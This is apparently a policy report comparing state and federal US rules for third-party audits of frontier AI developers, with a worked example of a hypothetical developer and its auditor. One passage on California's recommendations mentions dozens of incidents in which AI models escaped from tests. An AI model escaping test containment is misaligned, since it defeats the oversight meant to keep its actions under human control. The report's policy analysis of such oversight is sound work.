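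| Subject | New York bills | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer followed its framework; where the framework is unclear; redactions; whether the developer's statements fit the findings | Compliance with all of Section 10 |
| Failures to report | "Any instances of noncompliance" | Material deviations, and whether the developer substantially complied |
| Internal controls | Not mentioned | A detailed assessment |
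| Access | Anything reasonably necessary and everything sent to the state's AI office, which must also set a required level of access | Anything reasonably necessary; the developer may restrict copying and insist on on-site review |
| Who may audit | Until 2029, any non-affiliate with no financial stake in the developer, or the reverse; then only verifiers the state has accredited | A competent outsider with no financial interest, or the reverse |
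| Payment | May not depend on the result | Same |
| Publication | The auditor publishes a summary within 60 days; the developer links to it within 15 more | The developer publishes a summary and the redacted report within 30 days |
| What officials can read | The full report | A redacted copy |
| How long the developer keeps the report | At least five years | While a frontier model is in use, plus five years |
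| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking any of these rules | Same amounts, for not having the audit done |

New York's text would fix some of the weaknesses in the Illinois act. The auditor, not the developer, would write the public summary. Officials could read the redacted passages before deciding whether to sue. The auditor would also have to point out where the framework is too unclear to check, which would partly restore the lost requirement for a detailed plan.

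The public would see less than in Illinois, however, because the bills require only a summary to be published and exempt the report itself from public-records requests. They also don't require the lead auditor's signature, although the AI office could add that requirement when it decides what a report must contain.

The bills would take effect 30 days after the governor signed them, once the RAISE Act is in force. If she signed them in March 2027, New York's audit requirement would begin about eight months before Illinois's. But the office would have until July 1, 2028 to write its rules on accreditation, access and report contents, so the first auditors would have little guidance.

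If legislators don't pass the bills by the end of December 2026, when the two-year session ends, sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The second RAISE Act that StateScoop described has a similar aim, so the idea is likely to return.

### Michigan and Massachusetts

Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require an outside audit, but in mid-2026 CSIS described it as not close to final approval. It too will lapse if legislators don't pass it by the end of the year. According to CSIS, the bill covers a developer that spends more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over 12 months. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore need an audit in Michigan but not in Illinois. The definitions in the three enacted laws differ from one another much less than this.

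CSIS also warns that auditors could face penalties under both the Michigan bill and the Illinois law, but the main penalty clause in the Illinois law applies only to large developers.

Massachusetts legislators have considered two approaches. S. 2630 resembles California's law and leaves outside assessment optional. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) is a more ambitious proposal, which Senator Rush offered in July as an amendment to an economic development bill.

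The amendment copies the Illinois audit almost word for word but would start it as early as January 1, 2027. It also adds two duties that deal with model safety, which the Illinois audit leaves out. The developer would publish a report on the risks of its models at least every 180 days, and outside evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluators would also say publicly whether they disagreed with the developer's view of the risk.

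It would also be expensive. An evaluation every 120 days means at least three a year, and if each cost as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-1 audit, they would add $0.9 million to $1.8 million to the cost of the yearly audit.

Before accepting any of this work, the auditor or evaluator would certify its independence to the attorney general and disclose its funding and other recent work for the developer. The attorney general would explore licensing evaluators and, if legislators provided the money, help fund them. The office could also publish ratings of their work. These ratings could reward evaluators for finding real problems, though they would be based partly on developers' views.

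### One developer, one auditor, two states

Suppose New York passes its bills unchanged in 2027, and Northmere hires Lakeshore Assurance to audit its conduct during 2028 for both New York and Illinois. Ruth Kessler, the lead auditor, can use much of the same fieldwork for both states.

| Work | Which state needs it? |
|---|---|
| List the year's models and match test logs with release dates | Both |
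| Sample the alarms and test the controls on copying model weights | Both |
| Check redactions | Both, once if Northmere publishes the same documents |
| Compare Northmere's statements with the evidence | Both, but New York adds statements to government bodies |
| Look for promises too vague to check | New York |
| Check the contents of transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk and all the internal controls | Illinois |
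| Write the conclusions | Both, separately |

Kessler needs to investigate the August hacking test, which ended three days after release, only once, but she must describe it differently for each state. For Illinois, she concludes that Northmere substantially complied, with one material deviation. For New York, she lists the late test as an instance of noncompliance. She also reports that Northmere's August 15 transparency report, which wrongly stated that the tests were complete, contradicts her findings. Illinois exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but under the New York bills the only question is whether the statement is consistent with the findings.

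Kessler also has to interpret "any instances of noncompliance" carefully. If New York expected her to find every failure, she would have to check every serious alarm instead of a sample of 60. The more sensible reading is that she must report every failure she finds, including minor ones, and explain that she used a sample. New York's regulations should settle which reading applies before auditors set their prices.

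By the earlier estimate, a check of procedures for Illinois alone costs $768,000. If New York's additions take another 12 weeks of work at $8,000 a week, the combined audit costs $864,000. Two auditors each starting from scratch would cost about $1.5 million. Auditing six developers would take about 36 full-time auditors if the audits were separate and about 20 if they were combined, so sharing fieldwork matters more for the supply of auditors than for developers' budgets.

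Kessler should still write two reports. New York officials could read everything in her New York report, so Northmere would object to including material that only Illinois requires. She also needs permission to publish New York's summary. The Illinois act lets a developer impose confidentiality on its auditor but doesn't require it. A contract that forbade all publication would make it impossible to follow the New York rules, but Northmere could avoid that conflict by changing the contract.

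### When an auditor qualifies in only one state

An auditor that Illinois accepts could fail another state's test in several ways:

- Lakeshore has no New York accreditation. It could finish the 2028 audit under a contract signed that year, but Northmere could not hire it for New York's audit from January 1, 2029.
- Fernhill, the nonprofit that helped to design Northmere's hacking test, could perhaps audit that test for Illinois, but not in an audit that AB 1405 covers. New York's answer would depend on its accreditation rules.
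- A small evaluator that earns half its income from Northmere might have no financial interest in the company under Illinois law, if it receives only fees. The Massachusetts amendment would exclude it for being financially dependent.

An auditor could also qualify in New York but not in Illinois. The New York bills explicitly ban financial stakes only until 2029. From then on, accreditation has to address conflicts of interest. If the office wrote a loose rule on conflicts, it could accredit an auditor that owned a few Northmere shares, but Illinois would still exclude that auditor.

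Northmere can comply with all of these rules by hiring one auditor who passes every state's test or a different auditor in each state. The risk is that too few auditors will qualify in every state. If New York accredited only three firms and each had a disqualifying tie under another state's rules, Northmere would have to pay for separate audits. The same would happen if California adopted its agency's suggestion to assign auditors and chose a firm that New York had not accredited.

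### Whether California registration reaches an Illinois audit

California's ban on unregistered auditors, which begins on January 1, 2029, applies only to a "covered AI audit". An Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 defined such an audit as one that a state statute requires. The final text, published by CalMatters, instead covers any audit of controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law".

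Even if "state law" means only California law, the rule could reach Kessler's work for Illinois. Northmere has one safety framework, which California also requires it to follow. When Kessler tests the software meant to block a release until the safety tests are finished, she is testing a control that Northmere needs to comply with California law, even if her contract mentions only Illinois.

Another part of AB 1405 supports a narrower reading. When auditors register, they must list the California laws under which they carry out covered audits, which suggests that an audit done only under Illinois law isn't a covered audit.

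AB 1405 also contains an exception, under which it may not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by another statute that becomes operative before the chapter's "effective dates". The Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028, before California's ban on unregistered auditors starts but after January 1, 2027, when a California statute signed in September 2026 would normally take effect. The exception therefore protects Illinois audits only if "effective dates" refers to the start of the ban.

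The registration rule probably doesn't cover an audit done only for Illinois, but an auditor with staff or clients in California should register anyway. Kessler will be halfway through her first Illinois audit when the ban begins, and she plans to sign it in March 2029. Registering takes only a fee and some paperwork, and it would avoid a dispute over whether she may finish. If Northmere also asks her to check its compliance with California's SB 53, she clearly has to register.

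### Whether the variety is worth its cost

Most of the cost figures cited against a patchwork of state rules come from other kinds of regulation. An opinion piece, Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. It also says California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. Its main example is a hiring tool that must satisfy different rules in California, Colorado and New York City. Those differences are a real problem for the company behind the tool, but that company isn't required to undergo a frontier audit.

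Another opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, cites studies linking the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. The GDPR applies to small app makers as well as large companies, while the frontier laws place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The frontier laws are therefore less likely to keep newcomers out.

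State audit rules slightly favor the largest developers. Northmere's combined audit would cost about 0.17% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but only about 0.001% for one earning $68 billion a year, Anthropic's recent pace. Adding more states would widen the gap, but even ten additions the size of New York's would cost less than $1 million.

Delays may be a bigger problem than fees. *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, warned of scarce auditors and long waits when the RAISE Act still included audits. This is a stronger objection than the one about fees, because there are few specialists and several states could need them in the same months. A late audit would not block a release under the Illinois act, but it could distract the safety staff who have to answer the auditor's questions.

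The policy analyst Adam Thierer raised a political objection, largely separate from cost, when he told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard" partly supports his complaint. A shared template makes it cheaper to comply with several states' laws, but it also gives a few legislatures influence over companies and customers everywhere.

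Thierer also cited more than 1,000 pending AI bills as a sign of the danger, but that total is weak evidence about frontier developers. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that states introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on all kinds of subjects. Dunne describes the three frontier laws as a coherent set and expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. That is plausible for published frameworks, but a single audit can't satisfy two states that accept different auditors.

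Supporters of state action stress what the laws have in common and what can be learned from them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This endorsement is notable because the think tank generally favors free markets, but it covers transparency and not necessarily audits.

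CSIS sees states as testing grounds for regulation, where the most burdensome proposals failed and more modest ones became law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, similarly argues that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so as a group they have interests on both sides of the regulation.

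Learning from frontier laws is harder than these reports suggest. When one state raises its minimum wage, researchers can compare its workers with those across the border. But the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to the same few developers, and an auditor hired for Illinois examines practices that affect customers in all three states. If Northmere tests its models more carefully in 2028, comparing Illinois with California won't show whether the audit was the reason. There is also less to learn when states copy each other's laws, and CSIS suggests that California's final text had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed.

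Duplicate audits, which developers want to avoid, would provide the most useful comparison. If an auditor chosen under Illinois's loose test and one accredited by New York both examined Northmere for the same year, officials could see whether the New York auditor found failures that the Illinois auditor missed. Two audits would cost about $670,000 more than a combined one and tie up scarce specialists, so duplication makes sense for only one or two developers a year.

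## Making one audit count in every jurisdiction

If New York passes its bills on third-party verifiers, Northmere will have to be audited for two states for the same year, and separate audits would cost about $670,000 more than a combined one. The ways to avoid this duplication range from just a contract between the developer and its auditor to preemption, in which Congress overrides state law.

### One audit built to the strictest rule

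Northmere and its lead auditor, Ruth Kessler, could write one contract containing the strictest term on each subject from the state laws and New York's bills. They could do this without waiting for any government.

| Subject | Strictest term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All of Section 10, plus promises too vague to check and statements to government bodies | Illinois act and New York bills |
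| Failures to report | Every failure the auditor finds, with the material ones marked | New York bills |
| Evidence the auditor did not see | A list in the report | AB 1405, California |
| Auditor's earlier work | No judging of its own work | AB 1405 |
| Auditor's records | Ten years at least | AB 1405 |
| Signature | The lead auditor's | Illinois act |

One team could then do all the fieldwork, and Northmere would be fairly well prepared if another state copied one of these laws. Utah legislators, for example, are considering whether to require audits.

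The method works for rules that differ in degree, such as how long to keep records, but not when New York refuses to accredit an auditor whom Illinois accepts. Northmere would also pay for work that no single state requires and give each attorney general a longer list of failures than that state's law requires, which a cautious lawyer might advise against.

### Shared auditing standards

A common standard would let officials in one state trust fieldwork that an auditor did for another state. It could set out how to confirm that staff tested the version customers received, how to sample alarms and when a deviation is material. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers first need to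 define what an audit would measure. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

Auditors, developers and standards bodies would have to write the standard, but Illinois might not have to amend its act to use it. The act already requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and a method that most frontier auditors had adopted would fit that phrase.

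The main drawback is that ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard, so one begun in January 2027 would arrive after the first Illinois reports. Companies that can spare engineers for committee meetings would also have a large say in it. State agencies could move faster by jointly publishing a short guide to terms and methods.

A standard makes evidence easier to reuse, but it gives Northmere no legal right to skip an audit. Northmere gets that right only if a government recognizes another government's rules.

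### The recognition clause in Illinois

Section 17 of the Illinois act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal rule instead. The Illinois General Assembly requires the state's emergency management agency to designate suitable federal laws, regulations or guidance documents on its website. Each one must:

- set standards for reporting serious incidents that are substantially equivalent to the act's, or stricter;
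- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways;
- require independent audits of a large developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the act's, or stricter.

No federal law requires audits like these, so the clause has no effect yet. Because it covers only federal rules, an audit under New York, California or European law doesn't qualify, however strict it is. Kessler may reuse evidence from such an audit, but Northmere still has to commission a separate audit for Illinois.

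If a federal rule ever qualifies, Northmere would have to declare that it intends to rely on that rule. Illinois would then treat the company as compliant only "to the extent" that it met the federal rule. Any failure to meet it would violate the Illinois act, so the state's attorney general could still seek a penalty. This is a good feature because both governments could enforce the same set of duties.

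Illinois legislators could extend the clause to other states' laws with a short amendment. Developers might then pick the state with the easiest audit. The clause already partly guards against this, because the agency decides which rules are equivalent and must update its guidance when one no longer is. New York's bills would probably not count as equivalent as they stand, because they don't require an assessment of internal controls. Illinois could accept a New York audit for the parts it covers and ask the auditor for a supplement on the rest.

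### California's looser clause

California's SB 53 has a similar clause on federal rules, but only for incident reporting. SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), goes further by directing the Government Operations Agency to let developers reuse similar audits where practicable.

That leaves the agency to decide which audits are similar and when reuse is practicable. If it interprets the clause broadly, Northmere could submit its Illinois report in California and pay only to audit what the report doesn't cover. This would save nothing for now, because California doesn't require an audit.

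It could matter soon, because the agency recommended compulsory verification in November. If legislators adopt that recommendation, the agency should decide which Illinois findings it will accept and publish the list before auditors plan their year. Otherwise Kessler would find out whether the agency accepts her work only after she has done it.

### What a European evaluation contributes

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests.

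The code exempts a developer from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searches early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

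The code recommends that evaluators get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, background such as earlier test results and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In some respects this access is deeper than what the Illinois act guarantees, since the act mentions only "materials".

The European evaluator assesses how dangerous the model is, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises. For example, an outside laboratory might repeat Northmere's biological weapons test for the EU before the May release.

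| Question in the Illinois audit | How far the European work helps |
|---|---|
| Did an outside laboratory repeat the biological test, as the framework promised? | Almost completely |
| Did it test the version that customers received? | A lot, if the laboratory recorded the model's digital fingerprint |
| Does the transparency report describe the outside work correctly? | A lot, for that test |
| Did the head of safety read the results before approving the release? | Very little |
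| Do two employees approve every copy of the model weights? | Not at all |

The savings would be small. By the earlier estimate, a check of procedures takes about 96 person-weeks. If the European report saved Kessler six person-weeks, the audit would cost about $48,000 less, or 6%. Northmere would gain more by asking the laboratory in advance to record dates and fingerprints and to let Kessler read its working papers. A confidentiality agreement that covered only European officials would make the European report useless to her.

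### Audits in the federal bills

Congress could make one audit count in every state, and its members have produced several competing plans. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. On July 23 they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised.

| Proposal | Who examines developers, and how often | Power to block a model | Effect on state law |
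|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | IVOs, twice a year | Federal testing program is voluntary | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An auditor who needs no license, every year; for the biggest developers, also a federally licensed IVO, at least every six months | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
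| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Government can block dangerous models | Overrides only weaker laws |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs, with approval needed before each release | Government can refuse approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal or outside use | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws survive |
| Bill that Anthropic circulated | Evaluators who need no license | Only after the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some laws |

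It isn't obvious who would license the IVOs in the June draft. *A view from DC*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls them "state-licensed". The July bill gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three latest proposals. It would set federal safety standards, hold developers liable for some unintended actions by their models and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three and sets no binding safety standards.

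Politico made Anthropic's bill public in October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

Representative Josh Gottheimer would rely on the government instead of private auditors. His American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review covered models before release, normally within 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. That is a good argument about testing for weapons, but it doesn't apply to checking test logs against release dates.

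### A closer look at the FRONTIER Act

The first of two separate checks in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a yearly compliance audit that closely follows the Illinois wording, including "substantially complied" and "material deviations". It improves on Illinois by giving auditors access to personnel and systems as well as materials, but it is narrower because it covers only the developer's framework. Kessler would report Northmere's late hacking test, but wouldn't have to check whether the August transparency report was accurate.

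In the second check, the IVO assesses whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. This check applies only to "very large" developers, which over the previous 36 months had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether the response is good enough. If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

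The standard for these assessments is vague. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of mass death. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree unless the Under Secretary's rules told them how to make the comparison.

An IVO risks its license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives it a strong reason to be demanding. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

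The fines are much larger than in Illinois, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that published its audit report 30 days late could owe $30 million. State attorneys general who opt in could receive incident reports and sue too, though a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

Illinois might not recognize even this audit. Section 17 requires a federal audit to cover incident reporting, but the bill's yearly audit covers only the framework, which describes how a developer identifies and responds to incidents. The agency could interpret the requirement loosely enough to accept the audit, though Congress could remove the doubt by adding incident reporting to it.

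### A federal minimum that states can exceed

Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does, but the act would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill that sets a federal minimum and would reject one that bars states from setting stricter standards.

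A federal floor would guarantee an audit even if Illinois repealed its law, and it would give auditors a common core of work. But developers might still need more than one audit, because any state could add requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether a floor would leave the industry with the current patchwork of state rules. Some of the patchwork would remain, but if most states accepted the federal audit, Northmere would need only a short supplement for the others.

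It is also hard to decide which law protects people more. The Illinois audit covers more duties than the one in the July bill, but the federal auditor could question staff and examine live systems. Under New York's bills, officials would see the full report and the public would see only a summary. If a court had to decide which law as a whole was more protective, both sides could make a reasonable case.

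Congress could avoid much of this by comparing the laws term by term. It could list the terms to compare, such as scope, frequency, access and the auditor's independence, and let a state keep any term stricter than the federal one. Northmere's single audit would then cover the federal requirements plus the stricter state terms.

Congress may not pass any law soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majorities from January at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to end a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes, and far too small to override a veto. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Even if Congress passed the July version in June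 2027, developers would have until June 2028 to hire their first auditors, five months after the Illinois duty begins.

### The administration's campaign against state laws

The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws are "onerous".

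The next steps were a mixture of persuasion and legal argument:

- In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers.
- In March, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act.

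The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over the Colorado law. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court ruled, so the suits resolved nothing about audits.

Political pressure has probably had more effect than legal theory. The Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House letter. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the legislation back.

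Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. This is roughly right. An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state statute, and an agency can override state law only with authority from Congress. A court could still strike down a state audit law on constitutional grounds, for example because it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Illinois should therefore keep good records of why its audit is worth the cost.

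In September, the administration itself turned to voluntary audits. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with the president. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's internal controls, audits and board oversight, which the president called "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026.

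These audits won't meet Illinois's requirements. A voluntary accord doesn't make audits mandatory, which Section 17 requires, and monitoring model safety is a different job from checking compliance. A developer could hire the same firm for both and save some preparation, but a firm that helped design the developer's controls in 2027 shouldn't audit them in 2028.

### The case for preemption

Supporters start from the fact that a frontier model is a national product. A developer can't sensibly train one version for Illinois and another for Ohio, so a state that regulates training affects people everywhere. But an audit of records interferes with the product less than a rule on how to build the model.

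They add that catastrophes cross state lines and are therefore a federal concern. Keith reports that Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle such risks. That is a good reason for a federal audit, but it doesn't by itself show that the states should have no audits of their own.

Supporters of preemption usually also argue that differing state laws are costly. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so nearly the whole figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers AI laws in general, whereas the duplicate work in a frontier audit costs each developer less than $1 million a year for each additional state. A better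 objection to duplicate audits is that they take up the time of scarce auditors.

A national regulator could also build more expertise than 50 small state offices, and the federal government, unlike the states, has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But no such regulator exists yet, and Butler doubts that existing agencies have the expertise and coordination to do the work.

Only federal preemption of state audit rules can give developers certainty. If federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, a developer that had just paid for a federal audit could face a new state requirement the following year. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform national standard for auditing as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. This argument would be strong if the federal audit were already working and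 as thorough as the best state audit, because a second audit would then add little.

### The case against it

Opponents doubt that the condition will be met. They point out that states acted because Congress did not. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how far it would go. A ban on state rules without federal ones would leave no compulsory audit.

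They also argue that AI changes too quickly for a freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the June draft. If that draft had become law on the day it was released, its freeze would have lasted until June 2029. California wrote its November recommendations after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests. The recommendations include emergency shutdowns and limits on AI systems that design their successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The freeze might have made some of those rules unlawful.

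Another worry is how far federal preemption would reach. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models but left states in charge of what happens at or after deployment. Northmere let customers use a model before finishing its hacking test. The company could argue that the broken promise concerns testing and so falls under development, and Illinois could reply that the failure happened on release day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could reach all three state frontier laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use such a provision in court to get state measures struck down.

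The July bill's wording is narrower but also ambiguous. It would bar "new substantive obligations" in three areas, including third-party auditing. If "new" means adopted after the federal act, the Illinois audit requirement would survive but California's proposed one would not. If it means anything beyond the federal requirements, both could be barred.

The most serious danger is that a weaker federal audit replaces a stronger state one. The July bill could allow this even though it is stricter than the Illinois law in many ways. Suppose a manufacturer with $600 million in yearly revenue has an AI division that trains a frontier model and spends $900 million over three years. Illinois would require an audit because the company's revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill would not, because its threshold for AI spending is $1 billion. If preemption applied to this company, it would no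 longer have to be audited at all.

A second gap is that the bill sets a 180-day deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for issuing a license. The duty to hire an IVO begins up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client, so an administration that disliked the law could block the adequacy assessments by licensing nobody. The yearly audit would still go ahead, but states would have given up the power to require more in exchange for assessments that never took place.

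Negotiations could make the bargain worse, for example if a senator offered to vote for the bill in exchange for dropping the IVOs and keeping preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges it harmful on balance because it overrides so much state law. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, sensibly told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

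The opponents have the better case for now, because every premise in favor of preemption depends on a federal audit that nobody has carried out. A federal floor is the safer choice. If Congress insists on preemption, it should at least keep a developer's state audit duty in force until the developer has published a federal audit report of at least the same scope, and restore that duty if the developer misses the next report. Northmere would then have one audit a year, with no gap between state and federal coverage.
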